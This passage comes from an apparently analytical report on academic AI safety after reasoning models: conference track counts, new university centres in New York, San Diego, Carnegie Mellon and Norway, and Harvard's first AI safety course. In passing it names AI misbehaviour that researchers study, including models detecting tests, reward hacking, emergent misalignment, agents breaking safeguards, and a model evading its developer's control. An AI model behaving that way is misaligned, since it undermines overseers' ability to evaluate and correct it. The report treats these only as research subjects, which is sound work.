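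The rule includes some irrelevant papers. Three of the five from AAAI-25 use "agent" in its older sense of any decision-maker, and one of the twenty from AAAI-26 is about medical reasoning across different kinds of images. Counting only titles that clearly concern reasoning models or agents built on language models leaves about seven papers at AAAI-26 and at most one at AAAI-25. The seven include *STAR-1*, on making reasoning models safer with a thousand training examples; *MobileSafetyBench*, a safety test for agents that operate a phone; and *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*.

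In the looser count, papers on older subjects (those that fail the title test) rose from 61 to 86, or 41%, slightly faster than the conference grew. The older subjects therefore kept their share of the programme, and papers on reasoning and agents account for nearly all of the track's small gain. This would be expected if the new systems had brought additional people into safety. But safety was gaining at other conferences, so the older subjects might have gained share here too if some of their researchers had not moved to agents. The numbers are too small to distinguish between these explanations.

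The track's organisers did not yet treat reasoning models or agents as a separate area. None of the track's ten talk sessions at AAAI-26 had either term in its title. Two were about learning from people's preferences, and most of the others covered attacks, robustness, benchmarks and evaluation. *STAR-1* appeared in a general session on methods.

Both volumes also contain papers with little connection to alignment as the call describes it. The first has one on exam questions written with AI help, and the second has papers on diagnosing melanoma, grading Chinese essays and judging the realism of 3D shapes. A classifier like Silva's would probably reject several of these. It would also find safety papers in AAAI's main track, so the number of papers in the alignment track measures the forum's size more than how much safety research the conference published.

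### When the call caught up

The call for papers changed more slowly than the papers. Nine months after o1-preview, AAAI (2025) reused the previous year's eight topics and twelve keywords for AAAI-26 and repeated its misspelling of "corrigibility" (a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down). Either the chairs had not thought about reasoning models and agents, or they considered the old headings broad enough to cover them.

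They rewrote the call for AAAI-27. The new version, from AAAI (2026), has ten topics and 22 keywords. "Superintelligence" has become "recursive self-improvement and automated AI research", with a question about how to supervise systems that do AI research themselves, including safety research. Other new keywords are:

- prompt injection and agent security
- AI control and monitoring
- multi-agent systems
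- manipulation and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily)
- evaluation validity, which includes the problem of models that recognise when someone is testing them

Several of these are clearly about agents. The call does not name reasoning models, but some of its questions, such as how to measure a system that can detect that it is being tested, became much more pressing when those models arrived.

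The timing resembles the earlier response to chatbots. About 19 months passed between ChatGPT's release and the opening of submissions to the first alignment track, and about 22 months between o1-preview and the summer in which authors submitted under the rewritten call. However, AAAI added generative AI to the call within nine months of ChatGPT's release, but changed nothing in the first year after o1-preview. Two cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and the second rewrite coincided with a change of chairs, in which Mitchell Gordon of MIT joined Hadfield-Menell and the others left.

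AAAI also gave the track more independence. *Main Technical Track*, the general call for AAAI-27, lists alignment as one of three technical tracks. Alignment papers were due on August 21, 2026, more than three weeks after main-track papers. AAAI scheduled decisions on them for November 30 and the conference for February 2027. AAAI-27 will be a better test of growth than AAAI-26, because its authors had almost two years to react to reasoning models and AAAI asked for work on agents. However, the later deadline alone could raise submissions, since authors who missed the main deadline could still submit to the alignment track.

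### Workshops and separate conferences

Workshops can follow new subjects more closely than a track can, because the organisers choose a new set each year. In 2023 the SafeAI workshop received 48 submissions and accepted 17 as full papers. AAAI-25 had 49 workshops, according to Chaudhri, Deshwal and colleagues, and at least one, on governance and alignment, was about safety in a broad sense. By January 2026 there was a workshop specifically about trustworthy agents. Trustworthy Agentic AI's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists studies of how to defend agents that call other software, how to judge whether an agent using a computer has finished its task, and how several agents can cooperate to break a model's safeguards.

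These examples suggest that the subjects of safety workshops changed, but they cannot show that such workshops became more common. Conferences have a limited number of rooms, so a workshop on agents may replace one on another safety problem. The examples also come from only one conference, AAAI, and workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR may have developed differently.

A fair count of safety workshops across conferences would need a fixed rule, for example that a workshop counts if its title or official description names the safety, alignment, oversight or misuse of AI systems as a main subject. Without such a rule, someone could greatly inflate the total by including general workshops on trustworthy AI or explainability. The count would also need to be expressed as a share of all workshops, as with safety papers.

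Some organisers have started meetings outside the established conferences. AI Safety Tokyo and the company Noeon Research held a safety conference in Tokyo in April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released. The second edition, *Tokyo AI Safety 2025*, aimed to build up safety research in Japan. *Tokyo AI Safety 2025 Call for Papers* says that editors rather than peer reviewers would choose the contributions. Selection by editors makes the conference easier to start than an academic one, but less useful to young researchers who need publications to get a job.

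The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is closer to a learned society. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and its second there a year later. The first took place only five months after o1-preview, and it usually takes longer than that to found an association and organise an international conference, so it more likely grew out of the interest that followed ChatGPT. The conference also covers ethics, so safety still lacks the peer-reviewed conference of its own that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for.

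## New York's state-backed centre at Binghamton University

On November 10, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a campus of the State University of New York (SUNY). The centre grew out of a state computing programme that Hochul had proposed eight months before the release of o1-preview, although the launch came 26 months after that release, about when one would expect a reaction to reasoning models. The 80 or so researchers taking part already work at institutions around the state.

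### From a shared supercomputer to a safety centre

The computing programme is Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities and research institutes that share a supercomputer at the University at Buffalo. Hochul proposed it in January 2024, with $275 million from the state and $25 million each from Columbia, Cornell, New York University and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, according to StateScoop's *New York governor Hochul proposes AI research center*. The state budget that legislators approved that April included the programme, according to *New York launches Empire AI consortium* (2024). Empire AI started in October 2024, exactly one year after the idea arose, according to Newsday.

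Safety was a minor part of the case for Empire AI. In Caribbean Life's *Hochul seeks to make NY a global leader in artificial intelligence*, Hochul said that researchers and public interest organisations were "being left behind", with "enormous implications for AI safety and society at large". She also hoped for startups and jobs.

Empire AI is linked to the new centre through Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg LP and chairs Empire AI's board. In March 2024 he pledged $5 million for AI research at Binghamton as part of Empire AI, according to Binghamton University. On January 21, 2026, Hochul announced $30 million from a group of donors led by Secunda, plus $25 million in state capital money, to create a Center for AI Responsibility and Research. According to SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center*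 (2026), SUNY and Binghamton would immediately begin a national search for the centre's leaders and faculty.

By November the plan had become statewide, and the centre had added "New York" to its name. Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director* (2026) describes a network of more than 80 researchers who will stay at their home institutions and use Empire AI's computers.

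The research agenda still seems to have been open at that point. Binghamton University's *Fall Summit* announced an invitation-only meeting for November 12 to 14 to "lay the groundwork" for collaboration and training. A headline in the university's *Press Releases from the Center of AI Responsibility and Research*, probably about this meeting, describes experts gathering to "sharpen focus" for the centre.

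### Tasks and leadership

The centre's tasks are to test frontier AI systems (the most capable ones) independently, conduct scientific research and train AI safety experts, according to Spangler's *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (2026). Researchers will examine questions such as whether people can manipulate a system and whether it can compromise privacy, CBS News reports in *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026).

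Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* divides the research into four areas:

- safety and security, which covers both misuse and systems that do not behave as intended
- transparency and interpretability
- values alignment, including fail-safes against harmful behaviour
- repeatable science, meaning standards and shared datasets for using AI in scientific research

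Repeatable science has little to do with preventing harm from capable AI. Spangler's account of the launch also mentions research on how AI can advance scientific discovery, so the centre will probably spend some of its budget on work that Silva's narrow definition would exclude.

Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist, is interim co-director. She is also Columbia's executive vice president for research and was previously a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, according to Columbia University's *Jeannette Wing, PhD (RCEC Chair)*. The title "co-director" implies a second director, but Newsroom America does not name one.

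Wing's appointment gives the centre a well-known scientist with experience of running large organisations. But ten months after SUNY promised an immediate search, at least one of the top posts was held by someone with a demanding job at another university. Her position is only interim (Keswani, 2026, *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director*).

### Access to companies' models

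How thoroughly the centre can test frontier systems depends on how much access companies give it. Anyone with an account can send prompts to a public model and record the answers. If the weights are open, as with DeepSeek-R1, researchers can also study the model's internals on Empire AI's machines. Testing a closed model before its release requires the company's cooperation or a legal power to demand access.

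Neither SUNY's January announcement nor Spangler's report on the launch specifies which kind of access the centre will have. Binghamton University plans to work with industry partners, so the centre may get access through voluntary agreements. But a company that can withdraw access has some influence over what testers publish, which would weaken the centre's claim to independence.

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, does not seem to solve this problem. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. On the day of the centre's launch, a separate state office opened the portal through which large developers must register. The blog post Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes whom the law covers and what it requires:

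| Developer | Definition | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | has a foundation model trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations | publish transparency reports on its models; report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | the same, and also register with the state and publish a safety framework |

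None of these duties gives outside researchers access to a model. The centre can read the same published frameworks and transparency reports as everyone else.

The incident reports would be more valuable, because they should describe real failures. Bot Mutiny objects that the law exempts them from public records requests. Defenders of such exemptions usually argue that companies report more candidly in private, and that published details of a weakness could help attackers. If the state shared the reports in confidence with the centre's researchers, they could learn from incidents that other academics never hear about. Otherwise, the law will help the centre mainly by creating demand for people who can judge companies' safety frameworks.

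### How much of the capacity is new

Binghamton University's *Binghamton receives largest academic gift in University history to establish AI center* (January 2026) describes the funding as a $55 million commitment. The $30 million gift, the firmer part, pays for leadership, faculty researchers and research activities. The remaining $25 million is for a building and equipment.

The university's FAQ, written after the January announcement, still calls the state's $25 million "proposed". It says the centre will occupy a temporary building while the university lobbies the state to fund a permanent one. Spangler's launch story mentions only the $30 million.

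Binghamton University does not say over what period it will spend the gift. The table shows how many new posts the money could support if a full-time researcher costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and some research expenses. The last column instead shows the money divided equally among 80 existing researchers.

| Use of the $30 million | Money per year | New full-time posts | Or, per existing researcher |
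|---|---|---|---|
| Spend it over five years | $6 million | 24 | $75,000 |
| Spend it over ten years | $3 million | 12 | $37,500 |
| Invest it and spend 4.5% a year | $1.35 million | 5 | about $17,000 |

Since the university calls the gift "operating dollars", it probably intends to spend the money rather than invest it. Spending it would pay for roughly 12 to 24 posts, a lot for one university but far fewer than 80. The posts would last only as long as the gift, unless Binghamton made them permanent and took over the salaries.

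Almost all the researchers in the network already have posts elsewhere, so it adds few new researchers. Joining might still change what they work on. A grant of $75,000 a year could pay for much of a doctoral student's work on safety, and a shared programme could draw in people who would otherwise have studied something else. But if members carry on with their current projects, the network will not have added any safety research.

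Binghamton University presents five faculty members as examples of its AI research, and their work shows how broad that list could be. Zhaohan Xi works on making large models more secure and reliable, which clearly counts as AI safety. Yu Chen's work on detecting AI-generated content arguably does too, as a defence against misuse. The other three study online hate speech, clickbait and misinformation, and robots, including some that help visually impaired people. The five may not all join the centre, but the university says the centre will build on its existing faculty's research.

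The computing power is new to academia, but Binghamton already had ten approved projects on Empire AI's first machine when Hochul announced the gift, and other members of the consortium had access too. In January 2026 Hochul proposed an expansion, Empire AI Beta, which SUNY says will reach 11 times the programme's former scale. Safety researchers will benefit from that, but they share the machine with people working on biotechnology, manufacturing and the social sciences. A reserved share of computing time for the centre would add to safety research specifically, but neither Binghamton University nor SUNY mentions one.

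The clearest addition so far is the $30 million. Binghamton University's *AI Responsibility and Research* lists the recruitment and retention of faculty, postdocs and graduate students among the centre's main aims. Hiring a dozen safety researchers would create a substantial new academic group, but if the university spends most of the money on retaining people and funding their current work, the gain will be much smaller than the launch suggested.

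### Claims to be the first

Officials and journalists have described the centre as a first in several ways, and the differences matter:

- SUNY's January announcement calls it the first "independent AI research center" at any American public university.
- In a later summary, SUNY drops the word "public", which makes the claim even broader.
- Binghamton University's own page on the centre is more modest, with "one of the nation's first centers aimed at ethical AI research".
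- News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026) emphasises testing in its headline.
- Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026), a summary of a Politico report, limits the claim to programmes run by states.

The January claim is hard to defend. Berkeley is a public university, and its Center for Human-Compatible AI opened in 2016. SUNY does not define "independent", and no obvious definition would include the Binghamton centre but exclude Berkeley's.

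The claim about state testing programmes is more plausible. National governments already test models, as the UK does through its AI Security Institute, but it is unusual for a US state to pay a university to do so. The centre has not yet published any tests, which makes being first less impressive for now.

"Independent" could also mean independent of the companies whose models the centre tests. In that sense the funding looks fairly good, since it comes from private donors and the state, not from an AI developer. However, the leader of the donors also chairs the consortium that supplies the computers, and the centre will depend on the goodwill of a state government that has its own AI law to defend. These conflicts of interest are smaller than those that funding from OpenAI or Google would create, but clear rules on who approves publications would help.

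The state also had aims unrelated to safety. Hochul wants to double research at SUNY, and local officials expect the centre to bring jobs. As part of the capital funding commitment, Binghamton agreed to bring its name and logo closer to SUNY's.

There seems to be little published criticism of the centre, which is only a few weeks old. The university's FAQ responds to one local worry, that the centre is a data centre. The university says that it is not, and that it will not affect local resources because Empire AI's initial computers are in Buffalo. That should reassure people in Binghamton, although the centre's experiments will use electricity in Buffalo.

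### A reaction to reasoning models?

The dates alone give mixed evidence:

| Step | Date | Time since ChatGPT | Time since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hochul proposes Empire AI | January 2024 | 13 months | 8 months before release |
| Legislators approve the budget | April 2024 | 17 months | 5 months before release |
| Hochul announces the centre | January 21, 2026 | 38 months | 16 months |
| Hochul launches the centre | November 10, 2026 | 47 months | 26 months |

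If a centre takes one to three years to found, the announcement and the launch both came at the right time for a reaction to o1-preview and too late for a direct reaction to ChatGPT. But ChatGPT could have led to the centre indirectly, without any influence from reasoning models. It probably helped to prompt Empire AI, which brought together the governor, the universities and Secunda. The centre was then announced 21 months after the budget vote and launched 31 months after it.

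The reasons given in January 2026 do not point to reasoning models or agents either, and the announcement does not mention them or any particular AI product. Hochul said that AI was "advancing rapidly" and that New Yorkers needed confidence in it, "particularly in public sector applications". Secunda wanted research that could "explain how advanced models behave in real-world settings". Assemblymember Donna Lupardo sounded more worried, and called such research "an important counterbalance" to AI's "unchecked expansion". They could have said nearly all of this in 2023. But press releases rarely name the technical development that persuaded a donor.

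The emphasis had changed by November. The January announcement does not use the word "frontier", but Spangler's summary of the launch release gives testing frontier systems as the centre's first task. Slashdot's summary also gives a political reason: "While the federal government fails to act, New York is leading the way". Spangler's report does not mention reasoning models or agents, although a short news story could easily leave out a passing reference.

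The new law is a simpler explanation for this change than more capable models, though the models may have caused it. The law regulates "frontier models", and its January start date gave the state a reason to want people who could test them. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) also presents the launch as coming ahead of the new requirements. The law addresses the worries about agents more directly than either announcement does. According to Bot Mutiny, its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control.

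The best evidence for a spurt is the difference between Secunda's two gifts. In March 2024 Secunda promised $5 million for general AI research. Less than two years later, Secunda's group gave $30 million for a centre devoted largely to safety. Reasoning models and coding agents had arrived in between, and may have convinced the donors that safety needed its own centre. But donors often follow a small gift with a larger one, and Secunda had also become more involved in Empire AI in the meantime.

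Knowing when Secunda and SUNY began to discuss a safety centre would help to decide between these explanations. If they had a plan before September 2024, reasoning models cannot have prompted it. If they began in 2025, the models could have played a part, and the donors' correspondence or the original proposal might show whether the models did.

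## Smaller centres at San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and Simula

On October 28, 2026, less than two weeks before New York launched its centre, the University of California San Diego opened a much smaller one. San Diego's announcement begins with reasoning models and agents, which New York's first announcement did not mention. In *UC San Diego Launches Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence*, a story from the university's news service, Fox presents the centre as a response to AI systems that "reason, plan and carry out complex tasks" with little human direction.

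This is the academic centre most likely to have resulted from reasoning models, if any did. It launched about 25 months after the release of o1-preview, when a reaction would be expected, and almost four years after ChatGPT, which is rather late for a direct reaction to chatbots. But its budget is small, at $1 million over three years plus $250,000 in shared computing resources.

### What San Diego's money buys

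The centre is a partnership between the university's data science and computing school and its School of Arts and Humanities. It starts with two research programmes:

- AI Alignment and Society studies how training and evaluation affect the behaviour of AI systems. One of its questions is how people can judge whether a system is aligned when it may outperform them. Mikhail Belkin of the data science institute leads it with Eddy Keming Chen, who belongs to both that institute and the philosophy department.
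- Agentic AI System Evaluation develops independent tests of how reliably agents work, including an open-source testbed. Its leaders are Tauhidur Rahman, Lily Weng and Haojian Jin of the data science institute and Rose Yu of the computer science department.

The alignment programme clearly fits a narrow definition of AI safety, but the evaluation programme fits only in part, because checking whether an agent books the right flight is closer to quality control.

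All six leaders hold posts in existing San Diego departments, so the centre's leadership adds no professors to the field. But the centre may change what they work on. Belkin, for example, is best known for theoretical work on why very large neural networks perform well on data they were not trained on.

The money comes to about $333,000 a year, or $56,000 for each of the six leaders if divided equally. A job board's listing for an AI safety postdoc at Carnegie Mellon University estimates typical pay at $55,000 to $75,000. If benefits add 30%, one leader's share would not cover the cost of a postdoc. With the full amount, San Diego could employ three or four postdocs at a time and would have almost nothing left for travel, students or staff.

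The computing budget is also modest. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour for a high-end AI chip, $250,000 rents 100,000 hours, or about four chips running continuously for three years. That is plenty for testing downloadable models but far too little to train a model near the frontier.

Evaluating agents does not require a large centre, though. Princeton University's *SAgE* describes a project that does similar work with money from two philanthropic funders and several university programmes. OpenAI and Google also give the project free credits for running their models, which makes the testers slightly dependent on the companies they test.

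San Diego's commitment is small compared with those made to other new centres. A month earlier, UC San Diego announced $12.6 million for a new centre on addiction. Northwestern University's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) started in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, with $7 million over three years from the product-safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories, according to Campus Technology's *Research Hub to Explore Safety and Equity in AI*. That is seven times as much cash as San Diego got for AI safety after agents had arrived.

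### Carnegie Mellon's new centre and its older lab

Carnegie Mellon's centre for Conceptual Research on Safe AI (CoRe Safe AI) has almost the opposite rationale. On its website, the centre divides early safety research into practical work on the AI of the time, such as self-driving cars, and abstract theory about systems that did not yet exist. Chatbots then made it possible to run experiments on ideas like alignment. The centre welcomes this but worries that researchers who study only current systems will miss problems that arise later.

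The centre therefore exists partly to avoid being drawn towards the latest models. Its statement doesn't mention reasoning models, and it mentions "agents" only as one of the abstract concepts in early theory.

A recent theorem by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues illustrates the kind of work involved. It shows that no assistant can give everyone the same advice while giving the most help to people with good intentions and less than the most help to people with bad ones. Conitzer's slides from late 2026, *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, give the example of two people who ask a chatbot about ways to make a coworker unhappy. One wants to do it, and the other expects to be the victim and wants to recognise the tactics. If the chatbot must give both the same advice, whatever helps the victim most also helps the bully. The theorem applies to any assistant, whether or not it reasons step by step.

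CoRe Safe AI most likely opened in 2025 or 2026, although its website does not give a founding date. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer (2023) introduced his work to an audience that December and named only an older lab. On its website, the new centre thanks Coefficient Giving for funding. Open Philanthropy adopted that name in November 2025, but the centre's staff could have updated an older acknowledgment after the change. By October 2026, the centre was advertising a new postdoc position on its *Connect* page.

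The older lab is the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), which studies how AI systems can avoid harmful conflicts with each other. It had more start-up money than San Diego's centre. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements* page lists $500,000 from the foundation and another $3 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research. The foundation dates its grant to 2021–2025, so the newer centre seems to have appeared at about the time the grant ended. Conitzer's slides list both, so the newer centre did not replace FOCAL.

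FOCAL's hiring also shows that academic work on agents began long before agents were useful. In 2021 the lab advertised for a postdoc to rethink game theory for "advanced AI agents" (ILLC's *Postdoc in Game and Decision Theory for AI, Carnegie Mellon University (USA)*, archived job advertisement). On June 11, 2024, three months before o1-preview, the department advertised for another postdoc to make language models safe when they act as agents with access to tools (Carnegie Mellon University's *Post Doctoral Fellow (vc-llm)* (2024)).

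### Simula's two years of planning

Simula, a Norwegian research institute, established its Centre for AI Security and Safety in February 2026. Leon Moonen leads the security research, which covers deliberate attacks and misuse, at Simula Research Laboratory. Michael Riegler leads the safety research, which covers unintended harm and unreliable systems, at SimulaMet, owned jointly by Simula and Oslo Metropolitan University.

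The reasons given in the announcement are the growing use of AI in digital infrastructure and the resulting risks. Lillian Røstad, Simula's chief executive, also wants the centre to advise the Norwegian authorities on national security. None of this refers to reasoning models or agents.

Simula says the centre had been "in the works for nearly two years", so planning must have begun around the spring of 2024, about half a year before o1-preview. Reasoning models cannot have prompted the idea, although they may have made the centre easier to finish. Simula credits the momentum to its own successes in 2025, including a national research centre on ethical AI and an open-source tool for auditing the safety of AI systems.

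This is one of the few direct measurements of how long it takes to set up a centre. If San Diego had also needed nearly two years, its planning would have begun around the end of 2024, shortly after o1-preview and just as coding agents were appearing, which would fit the spurt hypothesis well. But San Diego was organising its own professors around a small budget, which could have taken much less time.

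### Eight university centres since 2016

A list of centres needs a rule, because almost any group that studies AI can claim to make it safer. Under the rule here, a centre counts if it meets three conditions:

- it belongs to a university or a university hosts it
- it calls itself a centre or institute, not a lab, project, initiative or student society
- its own description makes the safety of AI a main purpose

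The rule excludes FOCAL, Princeton's evaluation project and Simula. It also excludes Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies many dangers besides AI. These are the best-documented centres that pass:

| Year | Centre | University |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | Berkeley |
| about 2019 | Stanford Center for AI Safety | Stanford |
| 2022 | Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence | Northwestern |
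| 2024 | Centre for Assuring Autonomy | York, UK |
| 2024 | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University |
| 2025 or 2026 | Conceptual Research on Safe AI | Carnegie Mellon |
| 2026 | Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence | San Diego |
| 2026 | New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research | Binghamton |

The list is certainly incomplete, especially for China and for countries where universities announce centres in languages other than English. It is also biased towards centres that still exist, since one that opened in 2017 and closed in 2020 would probably have left few records. That bias makes recent growth look faster than it was.

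Three of the eight centres opened in the seven years up to 2022, and five in the four years since. Growth after ChatGPT is therefore clear, even from so short a list. A second speed-up after reasoning models is not. Two centres opened in 2023 and 2024, and three in 2025 and 2026. If centres open at random and the expected number is two in any two-year period, the chance of seeing at least three is

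$$1 - e^{-2}\left(1 + 2 + \frac{2^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.32.$$

Even if the underlying rate had not changed, a rise like this would happen about a third of the time. Adding Simula would make it four centres in two years, which would have about a 14% chance at the same rate, but Simula had started planning before o1-preview.

Some centres are also older than their opening dates suggest. The York centre continued a programme that had begun in 2018. Singapore's government made Nanyang's Digital Trust Centre, which had opened in 2022, the national AI safety institute. New York's centre grew out of Empire AI. Among the openings since 2024, San Diego's is the only one that both cites agents and has no obvious predecessor.

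The rule also matters for individual years. No centre definitely opened in 2025, but the University of Texas at Austin had an AI and Human Objectives Initiative by that September, when Carlsmith gave one of the first talks in its lecture series (*Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, 2025). The initiative might have counted as a 2025 opening if the university had called it a centre.

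### The closure at Oxford

The best-known centre to close was Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, on April 16, 2024. It does not belong in the count because it was older than any centre in the table and studied large risks to humanity in general, but it trained many people who later worked on AI safety.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed after what it described as years of administrative conflict with its host, the Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty stopped it from raising money and hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Lack of interest in AI did not cause the closure, which came in a year when safety's share of machine learning papers nearly tripled.

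Donors could not solve the problem because the faculty controlled whether the institute could accept their money and hire staff. A new centre is therefore more secure if its university has an interest in keeping it. San Diego's centre has some protection because two schools share it and its leaders have other posts. These arrangements also mean it could fade away without anyone formally closing it. If the $1 million runs out in 2029 and nobody replaces it, the six professors will go back to their departments.

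The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) shows that a centre can outlast its first grant. Ten years after it opened, its *Our People* page still lists its founder, Stuart Russell, first among the faculty. Like the alignment track at AAAI, CHAI has not yet had to run without its founder.

### What names do to the count

The names of centres are a poor guide to what they do. Only four of the eight in the table have "safe" or "safety" in their names. Searching for those words would miss Berkeley's, the oldest, and the two that definitely opened in 2026. It would find CARE, the Center of Safe and Responsible AI, which describes its mission as covering both safe and "socially accountable" AI.

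The work also overlaps. The Stanford Center for AI Safety includes fairness and explainability among its topics, and Stanford University's *Research* page lists an assessment of responsible AI as one of the centre's flagship projects. Berkeley RDI, which has "responsible" in its name, publishes *Agentic AI Weekly*, a newsletter about agents. Conitzer appears in the interim leadership or advisory council of a responsible AI initiative at Carnegie Mellon University and also works on safety under two other labels.

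Centres for "responsible" or "trustworthy" AI are numerous, and the following six are only a sample:

- 2020: Penn State's Center for Socially Responsible Artificial Intelligence.
- 2023: the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, led by the University of Maryland, and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras in India.
- 2024: a centre at Carnegie Mellon for measuring and testing AI, with $6 million from NIST, the US standards agency.
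- 2025: an institute led by Brown University for AI assistants capable of "trustworthy, sensitive and context-aware interactions", as Aupperlee (2025) describes them, and Cincinnati's Center for Explainable, Ethical, and Trustworthy AI.

Cincinnati's centre shows how different such a place can be from CHAI. It started with a federal humanities grant of $498,430 and about $165,000 from the university, and its plans include school lessons and a summer camp on AI ethics (University of Cincinnati's *UC to launch center focused on ethical AI*). Adding the six gives these counts:

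| Year | Safety as a main purpose | Including the "responsible" and "trustworthy" sample | Closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| about 2019 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2020 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2024 | 2 | 3 | 1 (Oxford) |
| 2025 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 or 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2026 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 14 | 1 |

If centres with the broader label are included, five opened in 2023–2024 and five in 2025–2026, so the slight acceleration in the narrow count disappears. A complete list of responsible AI centres could show a different trend, but the few centres devoted to safety would make up only a small part of it.

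*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) makes a serious case for the broad count. It argues that any research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Other researchers define the field by catastrophic risks from future systems or treat it as a branch of safety engineering, and the paper argues against both. It defends the broad definition as the best concept to have, not as a description of how people already use the term. On this view, a centre that works on discrimination by AI does safety research, whatever the centre is called.

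I think this is a reasonable way to define the field. But the narrow count is again better for detecting a reaction to reasoning models, because most responsible AI centres would have had plenty of work even if AI had stopped improving in 2023.

### Why a stated reason is weak evidence

Only San Diego's founding announcement clearly presents the centre as a response to reasoning and agents. Northwestern's partners spoke of machine learning becoming ubiquitous, Cincinnati's dean spoke of AI's effect on all human beings, and Carnegie Mellon's newest centre referred to chatbots. If we take the announcements at face value, one centre in eight was a response to the new systems.

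The San Diego centre's name and its plan for a testbed show that agents shaped its research programme, but they don't show that the university would have had no centre without them. An announcement mostly reflects what was topical at the time. When the chancellor and deans had to explain in October 2026 why AI needed a new centre, agents were the obvious example. In 2023 they could have proposed the same partnership between philosophers and computer scientists with ChatGPT as the example.

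Funders also influence how researchers describe their work. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists projects on the faithfulness of chains of thought and on reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the test. Many concern safety during "inference", when a trained model works out its answer. When a funder supports such topics, applicants have a reason to describe older interests in terms of reasoning models. But if the funder chose the topics because of reasoning models, and its money paid for research that nobody would otherwise have done, the models did cause some growth.

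If a centre doesn't give reasoning models as a reason for its work, that is also only weak evidence that it wasn't reacting to them. Carnegie Mellon's measurement centre began in September 2024, the month o1-preview was released, to test "modern AI capabilities and tools". By March 2026 it was hiring a postdoc to attack AI agents to find their weaknesses (Carnegie Mellon University's *Post-Doctoral Fellowship in Agentic Red Teaming of AI Models* (2026)). Agents clearly changed the centre's work, though they had nothing to do with its founding.

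As with New York's centre, early proposals would be better evidence of what prompted the San Diego centre than the account given at its launch. If San Diego's professors were already seeking money for an alignment centre before September 2024, reasoning models did not prompt it, though they may have changed its subject and its chances of funding.

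## Courses: Harvard's first AI safety class and others like it

Harvard's first course on AI safety, CS 2881R, began on September 4, 2025, 51 weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview. That is about when one would expect the earliest courses created in response. It is easier to tell what prompted a course than what prompted a centre, because a syllabus is dated and lists what students read. Reasoning models are a small part of Harvard's syllabus and agents are hardly covered, and several universities had taught similar courses before o1-preview came out.

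### Nine weeks from announcement to first class

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works part-time at both Harvard and OpenAI, announced the course on July 3, 2025, in a forum post, *Call for suggestions*. He had not yet planned the content and asked readers what he should teach. He wanted to cover many ways AI could go wrong, from malfunction and misuse to arms races and loss of control, and to borrow lessons from fields such as aviation and drug safety. About 80% of the course was to be technical. He also likes to learn from each course he teaches, and this one would give him an excuse to read recent research closely.

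Barak published an introduction to the course on July 20, and applicants had until August 4 to submit a qualifying exercise. Classes began a month later, 63 days after the announcement. Harvard had presumably agreed before July that he would teach something that autumn, so the whole process took longer than that.

Barak also seems to have taught the class under an existing course heading, which would have spared him most of the approval process. Harvard's official course evaluation (2025) lists the class as "Topics in Foundations of ML: AI Alignment and Safety", and his earlier deep learning course, *CS229br Foundations of Deep Learning*, ran under almost the same "Topics" heading.

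Reasoning models may well have influenced Barak's decision to teach the course, although his job in AI safety could have been reason enough. His *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* gives a more general reason, the significant chance that AI will change the world profoundly, but he was clearly thinking about recent progress too. He points out that the AI researcher Paul Christiano had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%, and reasoning models reached that standard the same month. Barak had also worked on the safety of reasoning models at OpenAI.

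### What the students did

The prerequisites on the website for Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) are proficiency with proofs, probability and information theory; an undergraduate course in machine learning; and the ability to train a basic neural network. Students later disagreed about how much of this they had needed. One thought some experience with Python was enough, and another wrote that the course "doesn't use any real math".

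The qualifying exercise was a stricter filter, because applicants had to reproduce a version of emergent misalignment. This is a finding from early 2025 that a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. About a quarter of the 274 people who filled in an interest form got in, and the class had 65 students, according to Harvard's evaluation.

There were two main assignments. In the middle of the term, students recreated one of five published results with a small change of their own. For the final project they wrote a paper of five to ten pages and presented a poster. Small groups could also volunteer to run an experiment for that week's class. The schedule on the website was as follows:

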